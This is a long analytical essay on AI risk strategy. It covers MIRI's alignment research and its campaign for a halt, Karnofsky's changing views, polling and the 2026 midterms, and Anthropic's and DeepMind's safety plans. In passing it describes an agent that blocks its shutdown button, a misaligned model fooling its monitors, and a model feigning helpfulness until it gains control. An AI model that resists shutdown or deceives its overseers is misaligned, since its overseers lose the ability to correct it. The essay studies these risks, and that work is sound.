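Muehlhauser thought that solving the problem of AI risk would achieve more than overcoming other existential threats. Managing the risks from synthetic biology or nanotechnology would give humanity "a few years or decades" before the next dangerous invention. A friendly AI could use its intelligence to prevent all later catastrophes and so secure a good future for billions of years.

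Suppose a barrier against AI launches has a 2% chance of failing in any given year. The probability that it lasts 50 years without a failure is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A correct theorem about alignment, by contrast, stays true. Once one group has proved it, anyone can copy it for almost nothing, whereas each country that wants a barrier has to pay for its own inspectors.

But a theorem applies only to systems that meet its assumptions. Developers may move to a design that does not, and the theorem would then be true but no longer useful. Muehlhauser's version avoids this by relying on a friendly AI that is already running to enforce the result, so its success depends entirely on that AI.

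MIRI's own views made sharing results harder still. In 2013 Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of going to "a random AGI project" that was about to destroy the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe. He said the project would need to have worked with great care from the beginning, and he knew of no technique that could turn a powerful, arbitrarily built system into a friendly one.

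Publishing the theory might also be dangerous. Muehlhauser pointed out that people could use knowledge about friendly AI to build an ordinary AGI, and that somebody would. Yudkowsky estimated that about 10% of the work concerned the rule from which the system would derive its goals, and the other 90% was building the AI to an unusually rigorous standard so that the rule kept working as the system improved itself. If so, a fully published theory would be mostly instructions for building an AGI, which careless teams could read. MIRI would have had to keep much of the theory secret, and the other six teams could not have used what it withheld.

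### Lead time

Yudkowsky thought the problem was very hard but finite, because human values are complicated but not infinitely so. He would have been fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to work on it and no penalty for wrong guesses. Muehlhauser worried that there might be much less time. Some subproblems needed mathematical breakthroughs, which can take decades and which money can't reliably speed up. The change to a world run by machines might also be sudden. If the hardware for AGI existed long before the software, the number of AGIs could go from one to ten billion as fast as people could copy the first working program.

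If alignment theory takes 30 years to develop and dangerous systems are 30 years away, work has to start now. Waiting for clear signs of danger would leave too little time.

In 2013, Karnofsky agreed that someone would have to solve the philosophical problems, but he thought it strange to attempt them with pure theory. Besides the better tools he had already expected in 2011, he thought more advanced AI would give researchers something to experiment on. He believed friendly AI was so hard that the chance of success was practically zero without such tools.

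Suppose alignment theory needs 30 years of work at today's pace, and tools arriving in 20 years will make researchers ten times as fast. If everyone waits for the tools, the work will then take three years, and the theory will be ready in 23 years. If researchers start now, they will have 10 years' worth of work left when the tools arrive and will finish it in one year, so the theory will be ready in 21 years. In this example, 20 years of early work brings the theory forward by only two years.

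That looks like a small benefit for the effort, but whether it is depends on what happens in those two years. Yudkowsky doubted there would be such an interval, because AI development might go faster than people wanted and be hard to control. By the time the tools were good enough to help, dangerous systems might be about to appear, and tools that helpful might themselves be unsafe. If safe, useful tools never arrive, the early start saves the whole 20 years.

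Tallinn had made a simpler argument two years earlier, in the conversation published by GiveWell (2011). He compared humanity to a patient with a terminal disease and argued that doing nothing was much worse than working on a cure, even if this was not the ideal time to do so. The argument is persuasive if the money has no better use, but Karnofsky was comparing the work with other things donors could support.

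### Why MIRI did the work itself

In 2013, Yudkowsky said that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change. MIRI's mission was therefore to "just go do it" by gathering people who could map the theoretical problems, raising money to pay them, and holding research workshops.

Muehlhauser had other reasons for moving MIRI from strategy research to technical work at the start of that year. He expected some strategic questions to become clear only to people trying to build safe systems. Technical problems also attracted very able people more easily and got a better response from universities. Other organizations had taken over much of the community building and strategy research MIRI used to do.

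Both men believed that safety had to be part of the design from the start. Muehlhauser compared AGI, imperfectly, to autopilot software, whose designers choose a different architecture because they need guarantees about how it will behave. He thought the quickest route to AGI was probably a clumsy combination of machine learning and other narrow methods that would be hard to make safe afterwards.

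Steinhardt was not convinced. He thought that the more technical work was done on safety, the later developers could add it. He also thought that statistical methods could be very robust and that logic-based approaches were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. Yudkowsky replied with the example of an AI that has made people happy in 10,000 trials. Its real goal is to produce smiles, and until now it could do so only by making people happy. Once it becomes powerful enough to make smiling faces directly, it covers the world with them. The trials provide little evidence about this behavior because they all took place before the AI had that option.

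Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI strangely brittle. They thought anything clever enough to be dangerous would surely know the difference between a smile and happiness. Yudkowsky agreed that it would know, but said it would have no reason to care. A working system can notice and correct a false belief because it leads to failed predictions, but a wrong goal produces no such error. This seems right, but it doesn't show that training would produce such a goal in the first place, which is what Steinhardt and Amodei found implausible.

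The conversation also produced a clear example of theory that security measures would need. Yudkowsky asked for a design for an agent that can modify itself, has a shutdown button, and sees no advantage in stopping people from pressing it. Steinhardt first suggested an agent that pursues its goal as well as it can but must always shut down when a certain signal appears. Suppose its goal is to stack red blocks. It will stack 100 if left alone but only 20 if someone presses the button, which has a 50% chance of happening. Its expected total is

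0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60

If the agent puts a hand in front of the button, the signal never comes and it stacks all 100. The button is then useless, even though the agent has obeyed the rule. Steinhardt accepted that his agent would do this. He thought the full problem was important, but that researchers had to solve several others first.

Karnofsky's main doubt was that the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and a hand-picked team. He wanted it to become an academic field like string theory. Yudkowsky would have liked that better, but he could not imagine everyone knowing how to build a friendly AI without someone having known how to build an AGI five years earlier.

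### The developer who ignores advice

None of this helps with the reckless developer Karnofsky described, or with Muehlhauser's seventh team, which is much the same. Better specialists would not help because the team does not consult them.

MIRI's only real answer was for a careful project to finish first and for its AI to stop the rest. That project would have to win the race while doing extra work that its rivals skipped. In 2013 Muehlhauser called it "quite a reasonable" objection to ask how a team at a nonprofit could build a friendly AI before the rest of the world built an AGI. Yudkowsky replied that he did not really think in those terms, but looked at the problem itself and tried to direct resources towards it. MIRI later gave up this plan and turned to policy and public outreach, as discussed in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

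## The case for awareness work and its record

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky dismissed "raising awareness" for the same reason he dismissed theory: a programmer greedy enough to launch an untested agent would ignore it. This is a good objection to awareness work that tries to persuade developers to be careful. But people also do awareness work to recruit researchers and donors, or to win public support for laws. Neither requires the greedy programmer to listen, since a law can stop someone who ignored the arguments for it.

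Even among developers, the objection applies only to those who know about the danger and don't care. In Tallinn's experience, many had never heard the case, and some took it seriously when they did. In the conversation GiveWell published, Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers "really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says". But Looks was still developing AGI. A developer who accepts that the danger is real can still conclude that a careful developer like them should build AGI first. Persuasion also doesn't stop Muehlhauser's seventh team, which builds an agent no matter how careful the other six are.

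### Recruits before research

Karnofsky complained in 2012 that the institute talked about a theory of safe goals but spent much of its time on conferences and online writing. Muehlhauser replied that the outreach had to come first. A research team would need at least a few million dollars a year, and a pool of able, altruistic people concerned about AI risk that was large enough to include a few exceptional mathematicians. He said the institute had lacked both until very recently.

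It built a movement to get them, through the forum LessWrong, the annual Singularity Summit and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky published online. Muehlhauser thought the novel surprisingly good at catching the attention of mathematicians and computer scientists. The summit had brought in Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and board member, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote about the subject.

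Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they showed that the institute was capable of its task. He added that donors can more easily hold an organization accountable if it has a narrow research goal than if it is broadly building a community. That seems fair, because Muehlhauser's defence could justify any amount of outreach unless someone says beforehand how many recruits are enough.

According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute focused mainly on community building from about 2006 to 2012, then turned to mathematical research in 2013. In 2017 it started a new programme with much more engineering. By December 2020 the research team that movement-building had produced had not found a solution, and Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, wrote that the 2017 push had "largely failed".

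### MIRI's campaign for a halt

MIRI had changed strategy before. Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

After the 2017 programme failed, MIRI spent two years looking for a better plan. In 2023 it made policy and communications its priorities. It wanted major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood the systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. MIRI kept some alignment research going, but doubted that it would succeed in time unless policy gave the field more years.

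MIRI gave two main reasons. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models of 2022 and 2023, were more capable than some MIRI staff had expected, which suggested there was less time left. And people outside the field were taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was TIME's most visited page for a week. Two leading AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, spoke publicly about the risk. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum later that year, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

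MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the change as a relative one, with less hope of solving alignment in time and somewhat more hope of an agreement between governments. The strategy statement more bluntly called policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" but rated every other known plan lower. Slow political progress therefore doesn't refute MIRI's choice, since MIRI never expected much. But the choice depends on alignment research being nearly hopeless, so someone who thinks that research is going fairly well has much less reason to make the same one.

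In 2024, MIRI's main plan was a moratorium imposed by law. If governments would not agree to one, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. Karnofsky had recommended security measures of this kind. In 2012, a commenter under his post had thought it too obvious to explain that "We should just make a law against it" was no solution, and imagined a student in 2080 spending $200 on enough computing power for an AGI.

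In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) stated the objective as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide "before it is too late". MIRI (2024) told its supporters that by the end of that year it had several new teams and enough money for about two years. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever made it. MIRI's governance researchers also drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips to check compliance. The draft depends on dangerous training continuing to need a lot of chips, which the commenter expected to change.

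A dissenting note in MIRI's strategy statement argued that research was still what MIRI did best. Its writer wanted MIRI to make technical arguments to government science advisers, regulators and company decision makers rather than philosophical ones to the public, and did not expect much regulation within one to three years. An outside commenter thought MIRI would fail to gain political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

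The dissenter's timetable has been fairly accurate in Washington. Efforts to pass federal legislation were still stalled in June 2026, according to WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

### Public opinion

Most Americans now agree with part of MIRI's message. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said "too fast". Roughly eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers.

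Little of this is new. In August 2023, a YouGov survey of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, found that 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported the result when MIRI's campaign had barely begun. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February 2026, and YouGov (2026) put it at 71% in early May.

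These pollsters used different questions. Pew recorded 16% as "not sure", whereas hardly anyone in the October poll went without an opinion. Leaving out the undecided, Pew's "too quickly" share would be

63 / (63 + 19 + 2) = 75%

The same calculation gives about 65% for October. The comparison is rough, but it shows no sign that the July 2026 incidents, in which models under test broke into real systems, made more people think AI was moving too fast.

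The pattern was similar in the year before those incidents. Pew Research Center (2026) used the same question in June 2025 and June 2026 to ask people how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. The share who were more concerned than excited went from 50% to 52%.

The public also favours milder measures than MIRI does. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a September survey of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI development completely. Most wanted it slower, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, so a politician could cite the survey to support almost any policy except a halt.

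### The midterm elections

An election shows more than a poll does about how much people care about AI, because voters have to weigh it against everything else. It also leaves a record of spending. AI-focused super PACs, which can spend without limit but cannot give money to candidates, spent $72.3 million on the November 2026 midterms, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), which draws on the newsletter Transformer's tracker. Of this, groups favouring light regulation spent $27.9 million and groups favouring stricter rules spent $44.4 million.

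The larger sum came from two different camps. The Public First network, which gets much of its money from Anthropic, worries about catastrophic risk. The populist groups, which get money from technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, object mainly to who controls AI. The industry groups' spending was only part of what technology investors gave. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, two of those groups' main donors, contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mostly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

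The results at first looked like a clear win for critics of AI. Leading the Future, the main industry network, lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. The populist groups campaigned against ten candidates, and all ten lost. Local voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

But Democrats were winning nearly everywhere, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the wave. Public First's record helps, because it backed candidates from both parties. Gage names four Democrats it supported, all of whom won, and five Republicans, four of whom lost. The two lobbies took unexpected sides in one Florida district, where Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had helped in the primary, beat Scott Singer, a Republican backed by Public First. Party explains these results much better than AI policy does. It does not explain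 the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom the populists opposed, but that is a single race.

Primaries are a fairer test, since the candidates share a party. The two largest networks spent $50.7 million on them, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarized in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). More than $15 million from both sides went into one Manhattan race, where the candidates included Alex Bores, a co-sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which makes AI companies report safety incidents and publish their safeguards. Industry attacks made Bores better known, but he lost. In North Carolina, Representative Valerie Foushee won with the help of more than $1.6 million from a Public First committee. Two races are limited evidence, but they give no reason to think that safety money decides primaries.

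Survey results differ on how much voters cared. In NBC's exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The same subject ranked 19th among issues in a New York Times/Siena survey, as the technology advocate Adam Kovacevich pointed out in remarks that Blaze Media's *Don’t be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026) repeated. The two results could both be right, because people readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it, even if they rank many others above it.

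The day after the vote, Hashim (2026) concluded in Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. But Hashim thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, because the Democrats' majorities would reduce their need to compromise and members of Congress would be less afraid of industry money. Hashim expected a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models to pass in early 2027, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

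In September 2026, before the election, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill closest to MIRI's aim, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. LessWrong commenters had dismissed the idea fourteen years earlier, and now it had sponsors in both chambers. But a bill needs only a sponsor to be introduced, and this one has not become law. In November Casar made a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would apply to AI systems that build better AI systems.

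### What moved the politicians

Politicians' behaviour changed even if public opinion hardly did. *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that in April 2026 Democratic strategists were advising candidates not to antagonize AI groups that had more than $300 million to spend. One former White House adviser said that for many campaigns it would be "easier to say nothing". An Ipsos poll had already found that 63% of Americans wanted a stronger federal role in governing AI.

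By September Democrats were loudly demanding regulation. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* traced these demands to two pieces of news in one week. An Anthropic researcher publicly resigned, saying that colleagues believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Then Anthropic announced that it had stopped suspected state-backed groups, criminals and others from using its models to develop biological weapons.

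The episode supports both explanations, because it included both awareness work (the resignation) and incidents (the weapons attempts). It also followed the break-ins that July. Years of advocacy probably contributed even to the resignation, because a warning from inside a company has influence only if people there have come to believe it.

Much of the anger owed little to warnings about extinction. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, found that Democrats won in November 2025 wherever they campaigned for limits on AI, focusing on the energy that data centres use and the harm chatbots do to children. Birnbaum and Allison, in *Data centres to deepfakes*, traced the resentment of mid-2026 to data centres, electricity bills and fear for jobs.

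It may still slow AI down more than those warnings have. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs told investors after the election that moratoriums on data centres could affect about 45% of planned growth in US capacity. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) is more sceptical about the ballot measures. Twenty-one of those that passed were in Ohio, and some only added zoning rules or a requirement for approval.

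The best evidence for advocacy is California's SB 53, which was enacted before the incidents. The law, which sets reporting duties for frontier developers, passed in September 2025, ten months before the attack on Hugging Face. Advocates and sympathetic legislators evidently did not need a disaster to pass a disclosure rule. They have not yet passed a ban without one, and it is unclear whether they can.

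MIRI itself gives visible AI capabilities much of the credit for making extinction risk a respectable topic among policymakers, and it names the release of ChatGPT as one of the events responsible. Most likely, capable products and alarming events make politicians want to act, and advocates then influence what they do, which is easier if a bill has already been drafted.

### The price of a changed mind

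The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, has tried to measure what each dollar donated to outreach achieves by surveying people before and after they read or watch something about AI risk. In a comment on MIRI's strategy statement, a member of the Observatory said the group had measured the effect of Yudkowsky's TIME article and that the numbers were "actually pretty good".

Turning such a survey into a cost estimate takes a few more steps. If C is the cost of a piece of outreach, n the number of people it reaches, d the rise in the share who accept its message, and k the fraction of that rise that lasts, then

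cost per lasting change of mind = C / (n × d × k)

Suppose a film costs $50,000 and reaches a million people. If acceptance of its message rises by 5 percentage points among them and a fifth of that rise lasts, the film has changed 10,000 minds at $5 each. These numbers are invented, and the least certain is usually the share of the rise that lasts. People who have just read an article tend to repeat what it said, so a survey taken the same day doesn't show whether they will remember it at the next election.

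The formula also leaves out whose mind has changed. When most of the country already thinks AI is moving too fast, persuading another 10,000 people may make no difference, but persuading one legislator can matter a great deal. In July 2025 the US Senate was considering a moratorium on state AI laws, which safety groups opposed. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recalls that its author wrote on the Monday that the AI safety movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight". Less than a day later, Senator Marsha Blackburn backed out of a deal with Senator Ted Cruz, and the moratorium failed. An evaluator would have judged the safety groups' campaign a failure on Monday and a success on Tuesday, although the groups had done much the same work.

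### Warnings that attracted builders

A more serious charge is that awareness work did harm. Some people decided to build AI after hearing that it could transform or destroy the world. In 2022 the blog Astral Codex Ten compared the result to a world where oil companies and environmental activists belong to one friendly "fossil fuel community".

The blog's account of this history is hard to dispute. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was an early advocate of AI safety and wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligence. OpenAI's founders presented their company as a way to keep AI from doing great harm, and by starting it they probably began a race with DeepMind. Safety researchers who left OpenAI founded Anthropic. It then raised $580 million, mostly from people in the same movement, who were persuaded by its promise of safety.

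This shows that the warnings influenced the founders, but not that AI would have arrived much later without the warnings, since other large technology companies were working on it too. Defenders of the founders add that if somebody is going to lead, it should be somebody who worries about the danger. The blog illustrated this with a choice between made-up dates, with either OpenAI reaching superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook reaching it in 2044.

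Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much each year of it reduces the risk. Suppose the careful company has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe in 2040, and the careless one would have a 40% chance if it finished in the same year. Waiting four years for the careless company is better only if each year of extra safety research lowers its risk by more than 2.5 percentage points. Nobody knows the actual figure. People who think alignment research is going well should tend to prefer the delay, provided the careless company would use the results.

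For the same reason, the blog was reluctant to campaign against AI companies. Public shaming would mostly hurt the companies that were sensitive to it, which were also the ones that employed safety teams and listened to criticism. Rivals that cared less would then take the lead.

In November 2026 many people took that risk by signing a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organized the statement, counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. It also pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. If a careful company gives up the promises that set it apart from its rivals, there is less to lose by shaming it.

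Yet Anthropic also gave $40 million that year to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First network, which campaigns for binding rules on AI. If awareness work helped create Anthropic, it also gave the campaign to regulate such companies one of its largest donors. Whether that makes up for adding a competitor to the AI race depends on whether the campaign produces laws that bind Anthropic too.

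## The case for combining the three

Karnofsky, who had once advised donors against supporting the Singularity Institute, no longer treats security measures and alignment research as rivals. In January 2025 he began working full-time at Anthropic, which builds agents and also studies how to make them safe. By then, two parts of his 2012 argument no longer held, but the part about reckless developers still did.

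### What changed Karnofsky's mind

In 2012 Karnofsky relied partly on the fact that hardly any computer scientists endorsed the institute's views. Karnofsky assumed that they had a strong objection and guessed that it was the difference between tools and agents. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal account by Karnofsky, describes how this guess came to look wrong. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues mostly took no interest in the risk, or feared that discussing it would make them look unserious, but they did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss it. When Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made much the same case as MIRI in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it attracted a lot of praise, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher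 raise the objection about tools.

Progress in AI also made tools look less practical. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for successful actions, seemed likely to produce a good agent faster than a good tool. Karnofsky's tool was also supposed to explain how it reached its answers, but deep learning made a system's route to an answer extremely hard to follow.

If tools are impractical, careful developers will build agents too, and will need alignment research to avoid their own mistakes. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) also reported more hope for projects that cannot improve by trial and error. In 2012, one of the main complaints about safety theory was its lack of testing.

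By the end of 2022, Karnofsky was comparing AI development to a race through a minefield, where a single explosion could kill every runner. A careful developer that hurries may cause a catastrophe, but if it goes too slowly, a careless one may build powerful AI first. Karnofsky hoped that careful developers and governments would together stay strong enough to contain careless developers, by stopping their launches or limiting the damage. To do this, they might need powerful AI systems of their own that they could trust. Karnofsky thought the situation would be nerve-racking even if safety added only 10% to the work of building a system, because some developers would skip that work.

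### A four-part playbook

*Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) lists the four parts of Karnofsky's playbook: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security.

The standards would begin as voluntary promises. Companies would agree on tests for dangerous abilities and hold back any model that failed until they could show it was safe and well guarded. Governments could later write the standards that worked into law. Information security would make it harder for thieves to evade the standards by stealing a model's weights. A careful company could fund safety research on the best models and use its first very powerful systems to make later ones safe. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, warned that such a company could also do great harm if it put profit and speed first.

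The plan needs awareness work, although it is not on the list. Companies make promises partly because staff, customers and officials expect them to, and a convincing demonstration of a dangerous model might persuade a government to act.

Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that misalignment was the biggest single issue in AI. Like dynomight, though, Karnofsky thought that somebody would also have to stop dangerous systems. One hope was that AI systems of roughly human ability would do thousands of years' worth of alignment research in a few months, and help detect and stop dangerous ones. Karnofsky disliked much about this idea. It leaves the problem until everything is moving fastest, and gives it to systems that people do not yet have reason to trust.

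Security measures buy time, research uses it, and awareness work supplies the political will. Suppose that careless developers will have a dangerous agent in T years, that alignment research needs R years to make such agents safe, and that security measures delay the careless developers by D years. The research is ready in time if

R ≤ T + D

If T is 3 years and R is 5, research alone finishes two years too late and a two-year delay alone only postpones the disaster, but together they are just enough. Awareness work can increase D by winning support for laws and reduce R by attracting money and researchers. The example overstates how well the combination works, though, because a careless developer may ignore the finished research, so some barrier has to stay in place for as long as such developers exist.

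Many people inside the companies want this kind of delay to be available. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Reece (2026) quotes the signatories as saying that society "may need the option to buy time". A government could build these tools without deciding whether to use them.

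How much the three parts depend on one another affects where money should go. If all three must succeed and each has an independent 50% chance, the plan works 12.5% of the time. If any one of them is enough, it works 87.5% of the time. Karnofsky's view was closer to the second case, since he thought each part helps somewhat even when people neglect the others. On that view, donors can fund whatever reduces risk most cheaply. If every part is necessary, they should look for the one most likely to fail.

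### Karnofsky at Anthropic

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky had fewer complaints about alignment research. Researchers could now deliberately train a deceptive model, try to detect the deception and find out whether they had succeeded. Such experiments had been impossible when the Singularity Institute was theorizing about systems nobody had built. Karnofsky also listed 39 projects worth doing, in technical and non-technical fields.

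By then, the 2012 concern about a greedy programmer applied to a whole class of companies. Karnofsky rejected the common description of the AI race as a coordination problem in which every developer would like to go slower but fears the others. He argued that too many developers either don't believe in the risks or accept them, and that they would be delighted to have better odds of winning if Anthropic dropped out. He thought that if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly.

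Karnofsky thought a company at the frontier could do more good by inventing safety measures so cheap that even unworried rivals would adopt them. But according to 80,000 Hours, he also thinks the risk cannot become truly low unless government policy plays an important part and everyone obeys the same rules. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through marriage, and an argument for staying in the race serves the company's interests, though his prediction about rivals can at least be tested against what they do.

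Anthropic's account of the race is a little different. The company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that policy with one whose drafting Karnofsky led. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's main justification as a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on what every frontier developer does. Both accounts imply that a lone pause achieves little, but they call for different remedies, because a trustworthy agreement is enough if developers all want to slow down, while those who don't want to would have to be made to by law.

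### Two lines of defence

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan combines alignment and security within a single company. Its first line of defence against a misaligned model is training. People reward good behaviour, and AI systems help them judge work that is too difficult to judge alone. For example, two copies of a model might debate an answer, each pointing out flaws in the other's case. Developers also train the model on unusual situations so that it behaves well in more than just familiar ones.

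The other line is system-level security, which allows for the possibility that training has failed. The company treats the model like an employee who might be a spy. It limits what the model can reach, keeps records of its actions, and uses monitors to flag suspicious ones for people to check.

The probability that both defences fail is

P(training fails) × P(security fails, given that training has failed)

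If training and security each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time. But a model that has learned to deceive its trainers may also be good at deceiving its monitors. If security fails in 60% of the cases where training has failed, both fail together 6% of the time. To measure this risk, a company has to test its monitors on models that are trying to evade them, because it learns little about the risk from tests on well-behaved models.

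Defences can also fail together when they share a component. A monitor that is a copy of the model it watches may have the same blind spots, and alignment methods may share weaknesses. As part of its recent security work, Anthropic is replacing outside software with its own, which Claude is helping to write. This removes some routes for outside attackers, but if Claude were misaligned, the software that guards it could be compromised too.

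### The dangerous valley

Partial success at alignment creates a further problem for governance. People will not give much responsibility to an AI system that often disobeys, and a perfectly reliable one deserves their trust. Systems between these extremes are dangerous because they behave well enough for people to depend on them but not well enough to be safe.

A toy model shows the shape of the problem. Let a be the share of important situations in which a system behaves as intended, and suppose that people give it responsibility in proportion to a. The expected harm is then proportional to

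a × (1 − a)

The expected harm is zero when a is 0 or 1 and highest when a is 0.5. Improving a system from 20% to 50% reliability would raise the expected harm from 0.16 to 0.25, because people would rely on it much more. The model assumes that people can see how reliable a system is. If they overestimate it by a fixed margin, the expected harm peaks higher and at a lower reliability.

Good test results can also give officials a false sense of security. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the best strategy for a misaligned AI system might be to stay helpful and honest, and wait while people made it more capable and gave it more control. Researchers might find signs of deception inside the model, but they would struggle to convince anyone without evidence of bad behaviour. Training can make this worse if it teaches a system to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Politicians became much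 keener on regulation in 2026 after visible incidents, and partial alignment could make such incidents rarer without removing the underlying danger.

Regulators should not relax the rules just because nothing has gone wrong lately. They could instead ask for evidence that the safeguards would hold if the model were misaligned. Alignment research is still worth continuing, since nobody can build reliable systems without first building partly reliable ones.

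### Amodei's November essay

Nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic still slowed down slightly on its own. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive proposed a framework for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and described the company's first steps towards following it. A September essay had called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for coordination with China alongside continued export controls.

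Anthropic has delayed the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants the time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Small-scale research continues. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

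Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, most of them from teams that train or run its models. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it is moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The company also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it now trains and runs its most sensitive models on highly restricted computing clusters.

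A separate trial concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Staff may use the model for safety and security work during the wait, once the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. The wait gives people time to study the new model before using it to build its successor.

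Amodei wants the law to go further and to apply to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) details his five principles for regulation.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment when a company starts training a new frontier model, starts using it internally or releases it, and disclosure of serious incidents |
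| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or a licensed third party, with official power to block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve the next generation, which the regulator could extend |
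| Pacing | Power to block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not kept up with their capabilities |

In *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, Deutscher (2026) adds that the auditors would use simulated cyberattacks to test how well companies protect their weights. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas. Companies would also remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the AI rules.

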